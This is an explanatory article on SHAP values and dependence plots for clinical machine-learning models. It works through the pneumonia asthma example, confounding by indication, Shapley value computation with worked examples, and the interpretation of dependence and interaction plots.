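# SHAP dependence plots and spurious associations in clinical machine-learning models: what the plots reveal and where they mislead

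## What is a clinical risk model, and when is an association it has learned spurious?

A SHAP dependence plot is a chart of how a predictive model uses one of its variables. In medicine, each dot is a patient. The horizontal position gives that patient's value for, say, blood pressure, and the vertical position gives how much that value raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is a method of dividing a prediction among the variables that went into it. Developers and clinicians use the plots to check whether a model has learned physiology or an incidental pattern in how hospitals treat, measure and record their patients. Such incidental patterns are common, and the best-known case predates SHAP by about two decades.

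A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital. The facts usually come as a table, with one row per patient, one column per variable (age, heart rate, whether the patient has diabetes) and a last column for the outcome. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match that last column as closely as possible for past patients, regardless of why they lived or died.

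In the 1990s a group in Pittsburgh wanted to know which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Identifying the patients at very low risk would save money and spare people with mild pneumonia a hospital stay. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight risk models from the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables for the models, including age, existing illnesses such as asthma, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

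Many risk models do their adding up in log-odds and not in probabilities, because a sum of probabilities can stray below 0 or above 1. If p is the probability of death, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). A risk of 50% corresponds to 0, a risk of 10% to about −2.2, and a risk of 5% to about −3. Adding one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 wherever the patient starts, but the effect on the probability varies: one point takes a patient from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. Logistic regression, the traditional method in medicine, gives each variable a single weight on this scale:

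log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × asthma + …

A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it, so anyone can read off the direction.

Developers now often prefer boosted trees for tables of hospital data. A decision tree sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions (is systolic blood pressure below 80?) and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting fits one small tree, then fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this for perhaps hundreds of rounds. A patient's log-odds is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. Developers like this method because they do not have to specify the shape of a relationship in advance. *Indication bias*, an online tutorial, gives an example from 34,253 intensive-care patients. About 6% of those who reached intensive care almost at once had sepsis, against 2% of those who arrived after about five hours and nearly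 7% of those who waited longest. Logistic regression fitted a gentle slope to this pattern and missed the high risk among immediate admissions, which boosted trees captured. However, a model made of hundreds of trees has no single weight for each variable that a person could read.

### The asthma rule

One of the Pittsburgh methods was a program that wrote if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give an example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5. On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the program also produced the unwanted rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

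That rule does not appear in either of the 1990s papers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, tells the story. According to that paper, the rule described the data correctly. Asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A model trained on the outcomes therefore learned to associate asthma with lower risk. If doctors had used it to decide whom to send home, it would have made them more likely to send asthmatic patients home.

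The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Their advantage on the 14,199 patients was small, but on another pneumonia dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived; 0.5 is guessing.) The team still decided against using the networks on patients, because they had surely learned the asthma pattern that the rule learner found, and it was much harder to see in a network. The network in the comparison by Cooper and colleagues had about 600 weights and a layer of eight units, each of which combined all the inputs. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could set to zero or make positive.

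The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the networks, because the team could have dropped the asthma column or retrained without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other such associations that no rule had revealed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

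The worry proved reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, they used an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each variable, plus ten terms for pairs of variables. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and people could inspect every curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the 1990s team had not noticed. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, later measured all three associations. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease, whichever type of model they used. For a patient at 10% risk, a 20% cut in the odds lowers the predicted risk to about 8%, a modest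 shift that is easy to overlook in a model that works well overall.

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for it, and none of the 46 variables records treatment. Cleveland Clinic's later *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* describes more than 220,000 Americans in hospital in 2012 with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. The asthmatic patients had 59% lower odds of death but also 20% lower odds of entering intensive care, so extra intensive care can hardly explain their survival. A Spanish study of patients with chronic lung disease, *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019*, found lower hospital mortality among women who also had asthma, and suggests that such patients may enter hospital with milder pneumonia. If doctors admit asthmatic patients more readily than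 others, the asthmatic patients in a hospital database will be less ill than the rest.

The two accounts have much the same implication for someone checking a model. In both, asthma is a proxy for doctors' decision to treat aggressively or admit early, and sending the patient home would undo that decision.

### What makes an association spurious

The treatment version is an example of confounding by indication, a distortion that arises because sicker patients are the ones who get treated. It can make a good treatment look harmful, since the people who receive it were already in more danger. It can also make a danger sign look protective, if the sign reliably prompts effective treatment. The intensive-care data in *Indication bias* show how badly this can distort a simple comparison. Patients who reached intensive care within 3 hours had more sepsis than those who took longer (5.7% against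 3.4%), but patients who reached it within 24 hours had less than those who took longer (4.1% against 4.6%). A real effect of speed should not change direction with the cutoff. The comparison mostly reflects which patients are rushed to intensive care and which stay longer on a ward.

A spurious association, in the sense that matters here, is a pattern a model uses that comes from how patients were treated, selected, measured or recorded, and not from the disease process the variable is taken to reflect. The word does not mean that the pattern is a fluke. Spurious associations can be strong and stable, and they can improve a model's predictions. They have several sources:

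- Treatment: a danger sign prompts effective care, and so appears to protect.
- Recording habits: an entry exists because staff had already formed a view of the patient.
- Missing data: the pneumonia database stored a normal result and an absent one alike as zero, so a zero partly means that no doctor saw a reason to test.
- Selection: the database held only patients whom a hospital had admitted, so whatever makes doctors quicker to admit will look safe.
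- Proxies for site or social group: a variable stands in for the hospital, or for ethnicity or income.

It helps to ask separately whether any such pattern predicts the outcome in these data, whether it will still do so in another hospital or in the same hospital a few years later, and whether acting on it would harm a patient.

Asthma clearly predicts survival in the pneumonia data, and the pattern seems to hold elsewhere. Besides the American figures from 2012, a meta-analysis of Spanish studies, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, found that among people in hospital with COVID-19, asthmatic patients had 27% lower odds of death. Yet using a model to keep asthmatic patients out of hospital on this basis could kill some of them, so the fact that a pattern holds across hospitals is no evidence that it is safe to act on.

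In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained a neural network on nearly everything that staff charted during the first 48 hours of about 21,000 intensive-care stays, without experts selecting the variables. The records came from MIMIC-III, a research database from a single American hospital. The network reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for two standard severity scores on similar patients. The entries most indicative of death included resuscitation instructions, the handing of consent to a next of kin, and "visitation by the priest".

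The priest's visit presumably does no harm. It takes place because staff or family have concluded that the patient may be dying, so the model's prediction partly reflects their prognosis. That works as long as visiting and charting habits stay the same. In a hospital with few religious patients, or one where nurses do not chart such visits, the signal would weaken or vanish. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, published in *Critical Care*, argues that if visiting patterns changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances and lead a team to act too slowly or intervene unnecessarily. Deasy and colleagues did not test their model on another hospital's patients, so this concern has not been measured, but the pattern seems unlikely to hold everywhere.

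Whether a non-causal pattern counts as an error depends on the model's purpose. A hospital that only wants to forecast how many beds it will need can accept the asthma effect.

### Why held-out patients do not expose the fault

The usual way to check a model is to train it on some patients and test how well it predicts the outcomes of the rest. Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. This check can detect a model that has memorised its training data, but it can't detect the problem with the asthma pattern. The asthmatic patients in the test set went to the same hospitals in the same months, where the same doctors got them into care quickly, so they also survived more often. A model that predicts lower risk for asthmatic patients is therefore right on the test set, and correcting it would, if anything, slightly reduce its accuracy there.

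A line of arithmetic shows where the trouble lies. The underlying risk is the risk a patient would run without treatment, and the observed risk is the one that appears in data from patients who were treated. For any group of patients,

observed risk = (share treated × risk with treatment) + (share untreated × underlying risk).

In an invented example, 25% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die without intensive care, 8% die with it, and 95% receive it. Their observed risk is then about 9%, below the 11% average for the whole database. The risk is 9% in both the training set and the test set because the share treated is 95% in both. But a model that decides who stays in hospital changes that share. If it sends asthmatic patients home, their risk rises towards 25%. The test set could not have revealed this because none of its patients went home untreated.

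The Pittsburgh project required that no more than about 1% of the patients a model labelled low-risk should die. Ambrosino and colleagues found a set of rules that met this standard, labelling 1,521 test patients (35%) low-risk, of whom 15 died. But all 1,521 had been inpatients. Both 1990s papers explicitly assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that may fail for a variable like asthma. Cooper and colleagues saw no ethical way to test it directly, since that would mean randomly assigning seriously ill people to stay at home. They instead proposed a trial that would randomise clinicians, giving the model to some and not to others, and they called accuracy necessary but probably not sufficient for a useful tool.

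More data of the same kind would not help. In a 2017 talk, Caruana imagined a model trained on a million patients with thousands of variables and a test AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. Testing in a different hospital is a better check, and would probably catch the association with the priest's visit. It could easily miss the one with asthma, because doctors there also worry about asthmatic patients.

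## How is a SHAP value computed for one patient?

SHAP uses a method from economics for dividing a joint gain among people who contributed different things to it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, and later illustrated it with a market in gloves. Two people each own a right-hand glove, and a third owns a left-hand glove. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove sells for nothing, so the three can earn $1 together. The method determines how much of that $1 each person should get.

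Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, has the players arrive in a random order and credits each with what their arrival adds on average. Three people can arrive in six orders. The owner of the left-hand glove completes a pair unless they come first, which happens in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3 of the dollar. The owner of a right-hand glove completes a pair only by coming second, right after the left-hand glove's owner. This happens in one of the six orders, so each right-hand owner gets 1/6. The three shares add up to the full dollar.

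For any number of players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = sum over all groups S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of players, S is any group that leaves out player i (including the empty group), |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is what the group would earn by itself. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight, the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, the number of ways to arrange that many things in a row, so 3! is 6.

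*Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce-Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) works through the formula with three invented drugs that together produce a response in 90% of patients. Drug A alone has a response rate of 40%. It adds 20 percentage points when added to drug B, 5 when added to drug C, and 10 when added to both. With three drugs, the weights are 1/3 for drug A alone, 1/6 for adding it to each single drug, and 1/3 for adding it to the pair. Drug A's share is therefore 40/3 + 20/6 + 5/6 + 10/3, or about 20.8 points. The same calculation gives 33.3 for drug B and 35.8 for drug C, and the three shares add up to the combined response rate of 90%.

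### Why this formula and not another

Many other ways of dividing the 90 points are possible. The case for Shapley's is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the players take part in two games and pool the winnings, each player's share of the pool is the sum of their shares in the two games.

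Shapley's 1953 paper used three axioms, which later authors usually restate as these four. In their survey of methods for explaining single predictions, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch why only one way to divide the total satisfies all four. The argument starts with a simple game in which a certain group earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Outsiders add nothing, so the null-player property gives them zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among them. Any game is a weighted sum of such simple games, so additivity then fixes every player's share.

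Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied Shapley's formula to machine-learning models in 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, and Lundberg and Lee's free software made the idea popular. SHAP treats a prediction as a cooperative game in which the players are the patient's variables. The gain is the difference between the model's output for this patient and the baseline, which is the model's average output over a set of reference patients called the background data.

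Lundberg and Lee state the properties a little differently. Local accuracy, their counterpart of efficiency, means that the baseline plus all of a patient's SHAP values equals the model's output for that patient. Missingness means that a variable absent from the input gets a value of zero, much as the null-player property assigns zero to a player who contributes nothing. Consistency, which has no direct match in the older list, means that if a model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before to every group of other variables, that variable's SHAP value must not fall. Their proof builds on a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, in which a property like consistency replaces additivity.

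One method in use at the time for explaining decision trees lacked consistency. It followed the patient from the top of the tree to a final group and credited each variable with the change in the average outcome at its split, so it used only one order of variables, the one in the tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) showed that this method gave less credit to variables near the top than to equally important ones further down, and that changing a model to rely more on a variable could reduce that variable's credit. Averaging over all orders removes this problem.

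The properties determine how to divide the gain once v(S) is known for every group, but not how to define v(S) when the players are blood pressure and creatinine, and that choice matters at least as much.

### Treating a variable as unknown

v(S) is meant to be the model's output when only the variables in S are known. But a risk model generally needs a value for every variable. Some boosted trees accept blanks, but a blank carries information of its own, as missing results did in the pneumonia data. A developer could train a separate model for each set of variables, as one older method did. That would require an enormous number of models, and the results would no longer describe the one the hospital uses.

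Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, replaces the values treated as unknown with values from other patients. To find the output when only a patient's lactate is known, the software keeps that lactate value, copies every other variable from a background patient, and runs the model on the composite. It repeats this for all the background patients and averages the results. This average is the patient's own prediction when all the values are known, and the baseline, or average prediction across the background patients, when none are.

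The copied values don't depend on the known ones, so some composites may combine values that would almost never occur together in a real patient. Conditional SHAP instead fills in values typical of patients who share the known values. The two versions give the same result if the variables are independent, as they are in the example below.

### A worked example

Consider an invented model with two yes-or-no variables:

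log-odds of death = −3 + 1.0L + 0.8A + 0.6LA

L is 1 if the patient's lactate is high, which is a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen, and A is 1 if the patient is over 75. The last term is an interaction that adds 0.6 only for patients who are over 75 and have high lactate. In the background data, 20% of patients have high lactate and 50% are over 75, and the two are independent, so ten patients are enough to represent the data. Four are younger with normal lactate (output −3.0), four are older with normal lactate (−2.2), one is younger with high lactate (−2.0) and one is older with high lactate (−0.6). The baseline is the average of these ten outputs, −2.34.

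A patient over 75 with high lactate has an output of −0.6. If only the lactate is known, the software sets lactate to high in all ten background patients and leaves their ages unchanged. Five then have an output of −2.0 and five have −0.6, for an average of −1.30. If only the age is known, the software sets all ten ages to over 75 and leaves lactate unchanged. Eight then have an output of −2.2 and two have −0.6, for an average of −1.88.

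| Known about the patient | Average output (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.34 |
| High lactate | −1.30 |
| Over 75 | −1.88 |
| Both | −0.60 |

Two variables can come in two orders. If lactate comes first, it moves the output from −2.34 to −1.30, a rise of 1.04. If it comes second, it moves the output from −1.88 to −0.60, a rise of 1.28. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 1.16. Age adds 0.46 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.58. The sum check works out:

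−2.34 + 1.16 + 0.58 = −0.60

The baseline log-odds correspond to a risk of 8.8%, and the patient's output corresponds to 35.4%. Lactate multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 3.2 and age by about 1.8. A SHAP value has no single equivalent in percentage points, because the change in risk depends on the order in which the features are added. Lactate's 1.16 raises the risk by about 15 points if it is added before age and by about 21 if it is added after.

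A younger patient with the same high lactate has an output of −2.0. Lactate adds 1.04 if it comes first but only 0.80 if it comes second, because the interaction does not apply to this patient. Lactate's SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.92, compared with 1.16 for the older patient. Age has a SHAP value of −0.58, and −2.34 + 0.92 − 0.58 = −2.0.

Neither patient's SHAP value for lactate equals the 1.0 in the formula, partly because SHAP values are measured from an average that already includes some patients with high lactate. For a plain weighted sum with no interactions, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the weight times the distance from the average. The 1.0L term therefore contributes 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.80 for anyone with high lactate, and the interaction term adds 0.36 for the older patient and 0.12 for the younger one. A normal lactate result adds nothing in the formula,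 but it gets a negative SHAP value (−0.29 for a patient over 75, −0.23 for a younger one) because it is below the average. The negative value means that the result lowers the prediction compared with the background patients, not that the model treats it as protective in an absolute sense.

Averaging over orders can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for an invented sickness score, which was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Starting from 0, fever raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added after cough. Its SHAP value for a patient with both symptoms is the average of these two effects, which is 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with two rival methods, so splitting the credit evenly seems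 to match intuitions about fairness. But someone who saw only the SHAP value would not guess that, given the cough, the fever had lowered this patient's score by 3.

### Computing it for real models

The example needed the model's average output for four sets of known variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets. The pneumonia models of the 1990s had 46 variables, which makes about 70 trillion sets, each requiring an average over the background data. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 variables, or about a million sets.

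The simplest way to estimate SHAP values is to sample random orders of the variables. For each order, the software switches the variables one at a time from a background patient's values to the patient's own and records how much the model's output changes at each step. Averaging each variable's changes over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its SHAP value, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

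KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets more out of each run of the model by turning the problem into a regression. It picks many sets of known variables, works out the model's average output for each, and fits a straight-line formula with one term per variable, equal to 1 if that variable is known and 0 if not. With the right weights on the sets, the fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. For a set of k known variables out of d, the weight is

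(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size k) × k × (d − k) ]

Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they show a variable's effect almost on its own or when added to an almost complete record. With ten variables, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The weight is infinite when none or all of the variables are known, which forces the formula to match the baseline and the model's output for the patient exactly.

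The lactate example is small enough to work out by hand. The older patient's two coefficients must add up to 1.74, the distance from −2.34 to −0.60. The two sets with one known variable give 1.04 for lactate and 0.46 for age, which add up to only 1.50. Because the two sets have equal weight, the best fit divides the missing 0.24 equally, which again gives 1.16 for lactate and 0.58 for age.

KernelSHAP works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. When there are many variables, it can use only a small fraction of the possible sets of variables, so its values are estimates that differ somewhat from run to run. Lundberg and colleagues calculated how much processor time precise estimates would take for a kidney-disease model with 333 variables and 10,745 patient visits. Methods that use only the model's outputs would have needed almost two days for the SHAP values, and more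 than three years for a fuller version that separates out the interactions between variables.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees. A tree five levels deep uses at most five variables on the way to any final group, so the other 328 are irrelevant to that group. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once, following every branch and tracking the proportion of all sets of known variables that would lead the patient to each final group. It keeps a separate tally for each size of set, because Shapley's weights depend on size. At the end of each branch, it uses the tallies to calculate every variable's contribution. SHAP values are additive and a boosted model is a sum of trees, so the model's SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

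The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of final groups in a tree and D the depth. The kidney model had 2,300 trees of depth five, each with at most 32 final groups, so the formula gives fewer than two million units of work per patient. By comparison, the number of possible sets of the model's 333 variables has 101 digits.

TreeSHAP has two versions. When a tree splits on an unknown variable, the default version follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way, which is a rough form of conditional SHAP. The other version computes marginal SHAP by comparing the patient with each background patient and averaging the results. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background patients. The two versions can give different values when variables are correlated, so naming TreeSHAP alone does not fully specify the method.

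Both versions are exact in that they do not randomly sample orders or sets, so a second run with the same inputs gives the same numbers. They divide the model's output exactly even when that output is not sensible. For example, asthma could get a precise negative SHAP value in a boosted-tree model that had learned the asthma pattern.

### Log-odds or probability

Boosted risk models work in log-odds, so their SHAP values are usually in log-odds too. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, and its natural scale is probability. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains a random forest for heart disease on the probability scale. One patient's SHAP values included −0.15 for the type of chest pain and +0.14 for a feature of the electrocardiogram. All the patient's SHAP values summed to −0.19, so the predicted risk was 19 percentage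 points below average, or about 36% lower in relative terms.

Probabilities are easier to explain to a clinician than log-odds, but Lundberg and colleagues note that no simple adjustment converts finished SHAP values exactly from one scale to the other. The software has to repeat the calculation with probabilities as the output. For the older patient with high lactate, the baseline then becomes 10.6%, the average of the background patients' predicted risks. The earlier baseline of 8.8% was the risk at their average log-odds. Lactate adds 16.7 percentage points and age adds 8.1, which gives the patient's predicted risk of 35.4%.

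For the younger patient, lactate's SHAP value is 9.4 percentage points. The older patient's value is 78% larger on the probability scale, but only 26% larger in log-odds. Some of that gap comes from the scale alone. If the interaction term were removed from the model, lactate's SHAP value would be exactly 0.80 in log-odds for both patients, but in probability it would be 9.3 percentage points for the older patient and 6.9 for the younger one. A difference between patients on the probability scale is therefore not enough to show that lactate and age interact in the model.

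### The choice of background data

Suppose the background data came instead from an intensive-care unit where 60% of patients have high lactate and half are still over 75. The model and the older patient's output of −0.6 stay the same. Because high lactate is now common, the baseline rises to −1.82 and lactate's SHAP value drops from 1.16 to 0.58. Age rises from 0.58 to 0.64 and becomes the more important variable. Both sets of SHAP values are correct, but they "answer different comparison questions", as Sarpong and Commey write of a similar case. The first set explains why this patient's predicted risk is higher than that of hospital patients in general, and the second explains why it is higher than that of intensive-care patients.

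Deaths are rare in most hospital datasets, so a random sample of background patients consists mainly of survivors. Liu, Ning and colleagues argue in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* that this distorts the results. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, using 44,918 patients in the MIMIC-III database, of whom 8.8% died. They computed SHAP values with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks that passes contributions back through the network layer by layer. They used two sets of background data, one with the original 8.8% of deaths and one with 50%.

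The team had marked 14 dots that broke with the general trend on a chart with one dot per patient for each variable, such as a SHAP value for age that did not fit the patient's age. With the balanced background, 11 of the 14 followed the trend. Heart rate, systolic blood pressure and lactate also moved up the ranking of variables, while temperature and creatinine moved down. To test whether the new ranking was better, the team trained new networks on only the top few variables. They also balanced the patients being explained by leaving out most of the survivors. The top three variables from the fully balanced analysis gave an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.733 for the original top three. The advantage was 0.014 with four variables, 0.003 with five, and essentially zero with twelve or more.

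This is weaker support for balancing than the title suggests. The AUC comparison shows that the balanced ranking picked slightly better variables for a very small model, but it doesn't test whether any patient's SHAP values are right. There is also no independent standard for judging the 14 dots wrong. Liu and colleagues accept that some may be genuine outliers, and they judged one of them, a patient with very high chloride, to be a genuine outlier. Two more dots disappeared only when the team left out most of the survivors. A patient's SHAP values do not depend on which other patients are on the chart, so those two patients had probably just been dropped from the sample.

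They also suggest that a background full of survivors probably leads to overestimated SHAP values for patients who die. The values do tend to be larger, but they aren't overestimates, because a SHAP value is always relative to the background. In the lactate example, if patients died at the rates the model predicts, a background with 50% deaths would raise the baseline from −2.34 to −2.10 and lower the older patient's lactate value from 1.16 to 1.02. The value of 1.16 is correct for a comparison with the hospital's usual patients, and 1.02 for a comparison with an artificial group in which half die.

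A developer who wants to know how a model treats a hospital's patients has good reason to use a background that resembles them. Ponce-Bobadilla and colleagues also advise that the background capture the range and distribution of the variables. If some dots stray from the trend, sampling several backgrounds with the same share of deaths would show which dots move by chance. Those that don't move may represent the patients most worth looking up.

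## How does a dependence plot show the direction a model gives to a variable?

One patient's SHAP values explain one prediction. To learn how a model uses a variable in general, a developer computes SHAP values for every patient in a dataset. This produces a table the same size as the dataset, with a SHAP value in place of each measurement. Bar charts, beeswarm plots and dependence plots all show this table, but in different amounts of detail.

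### Bar charts and beeswarm plots

The bar chart keeps the least information, because the software ignores the plus and minus signs of each variable's SHAP values, averages them over all patients and draws a bar of that length. In a cohort made up of the ten background patients from the lactate example, lactate's SHAP value is 1.16 for the older patient with high lactate, 0.92 for the younger one, −0.29 for each of the four older patients with normal lactate and −0.23 for each of the four younger ones. Its bar is therefore 0.42 long. A bar's length depends on both how strongly a variable affects the predictions and how many patients it affects, so age ranks first with a bar of 0.46, even though lactate contributes more than age for both patients with a high result.

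The bar chart also doesn't show direction. If every weight in the formula changed sign, so that high lactate and old age lowered the predicted risk, every SHAP value would change sign too, but the bars would stay the same. In a pneumonia model, the bar for asthma would look the same whether asthma raised the predicted risk or lowered it by the same amount.

The beeswarm plot, or summary plot, shows the sign of each SHAP value. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it together with the dependence plot. Each variable has a horizontal row, and each patient has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the patient's measurement, on a scale from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. If a row has red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, high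 measurements of that variable raise the predicted risk.

Lundberg and colleagues drew a beeswarm plot for a model of mortality in the general US population. The data came from a national health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974, and a follow-up study that recorded who had died by 1992. The dataset had 14,407 people, 79 variables and 4,785 deaths. The model's output was a log-hazard, which is much like log-odds but describes the rate at which people die during follow-up. Being male rather than female added about 0.6 to the log-hazard, which multiplies the predicted death rate by 1.8, about the same effect as being seven years older. Blood protein had a short bar in the bar chart because it made little difference to most people. But in the beeswarm plot it had a long tail of red dots to the right, which shows that high protein added a lot to the log-hazard for a few people.

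Colour shows direction only roughly. If risk rises at both ends of a variable's range, as it might for body temperature, red and blue dots both appear on the right, and a reader cannot tell at what temperature the curve turns. A dip over a narrow range of values would be very hard to spot.

For that reason, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, recommend using the beeswarm plot to find interesting variables and dependence plots to examine them. They trained boosted trees on 1,534 patients with mild stroke at a Japanese hospital, 262 of whom left the hospital with significant disability. The ratio of albumin to globulin, two types of blood protein, was prominent in the beeswarm plot, which the clinicians had not expected. The dependence plot showed that a ratio above about 1.5 multiplied the predicted odds of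 a bad outcome by about 0.74.

### Reading a dependence plot

A dependence plot shows the points from one row of the beeswarm plot, with the variable's value on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis.

A dot above the zero line means that the variable's value raised that patient's prediction relative to the baseline, and a dot below the line means that the value lowered the prediction. The dot's height does not show the patient's overall risk, since other variables may outweigh this one.

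The slope of the dots shows the direction. If they rise from left to right, higher values of the variable go with larger contributions to predicted risk. In an additive model, marginal SHAP values trace the model's curve for the variable, shifted vertically so that its average over the background data is zero. The slope is less reliable in a model with interactions, because the dots can rise over a range where increasing the variable would lower a particular patient's predicted risk. The direction may also change along the axis, so a label such as "positive effect" may be right for only part of the variable's range.

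Vertical spread means that patients with the same value of the variable received different SHAP values for it. In the lactate example, the plot has only two columns of dots because lactate is either normal or high. The column for high lactate has one dot at 1.16 and another at 0.92 because lactate interacts with age. With marginal SHAP on the log-odds scale, only an interaction or sampling error in the estimated SHAP values can produce such a gap.

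Colouring the dots by a second variable can suggest where the spread comes from. When lactate is coloured by age, the older patient's dot is higher in the high column (1.16 against 0.92), but the older patients' dots are lower in the normal column (−0.29 against −0.23). The order reverses because lactate has a larger effect at older ages, so a high result adds more and a normal one subtracts more. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that this works less well when the interactions are complex, because there may be no single colouring that sorts the dots into a clear pattern.

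The number of dots in each part of the plot also matters, because a model's predictions are generally more accurate where it had many patients to learn from. Nohara and colleagues put a histogram along each axis for this reason. A steep rise at the far right of a plot may depend on only a few patients.

### Blood pressure in two models

In Lundberg and colleagues' plot of systolic blood pressure in the mortality model, risk starts to climb somewhere between 120 and 140 mmHg, which agrees with earlier medical research. The dots fan out at high pressures. Among people with a reading of 180 mmHg, the SHAP value ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies the death rate by anything from 1.2 to 1.8.

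Colouring the points by age shows that age accounts for most of this spread. Younger people are at the top, so the model adds more to the predicted risk for high blood pressure when the person is young. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* reports the same pattern in a smaller version of the data and suggests that high blood pressure is less surprising in older people and may take time to kill. These explanations are plausible, but the plot cannot test them.

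High blood pressure could still cause more extra deaths among older people, even though the plot shows a smaller increase in their log-hazard. Adding to the log-hazard multiplies the death rate, and older people start from a much higher rate. If every seven years of age added 0.6 to the log-hazard, a person 35 years older would start with a death rate about 20 times as high. Raising that rate by a fifth would add more deaths than nearly doubling the younger person's rate.

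The kidney-disease model used data from 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease to predict which patients would progress to end-stage disease within four years. Its blood pressure plot also bends, with risk starting to rise at about 125 mmHg. The spread in this plot seems to come partly from blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

### Splitting the plot into main effects and interactions

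Colour can only suggest an interaction. SHAP interaction values measure it, by splitting each SHAP value into a main effect and a share for every other variable. With two variables, the interaction value is

½ × [ v(both known) − v(only lactate known) − v(only age known) + v(neither known) ]

where v is the model's average output, as before. The bracket measures how much more the two variables contribute together than separately, and each variable gets half. With more variables, the software averages the same bracket over all sets of other known variables, using weights like Shapley's.

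For the older patient with high lactate, the bracket is −0.60 + 1.30 + 1.88 − 2.34 = 0.24, so the interaction value is 0.12. Subtracting it from lactate's SHAP value of 1.16 leaves a main effect of 1.04. For the younger patient, lactate's SHAP value is 0.92 and the interaction value is −0.12, so the main effect is also 1.04. With the interaction removed, the two dots are at the same height, because the interaction accounts for the whole difference between them.

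Lundberg and colleagues also split the blood pressure plot from the mortality model into two. One plot shows the effect of blood pressure without its interaction with age, and the other shows only that interaction. Adding each person's values from the two plots gives the original plot. Most of the vertical spread in the original came from the interaction with age, which confirmed what the colouring had suggested.

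The technique can also show patterns that the other charts obscure. Being male raised predicted mortality at every age, so the beeswarm plot gave little sign that the size of the increase varied with age. The interaction values for age and sex showed that the increase was largest at about 60, perhaps because of heart disease in men. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high.

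### Other ways to plot the same model

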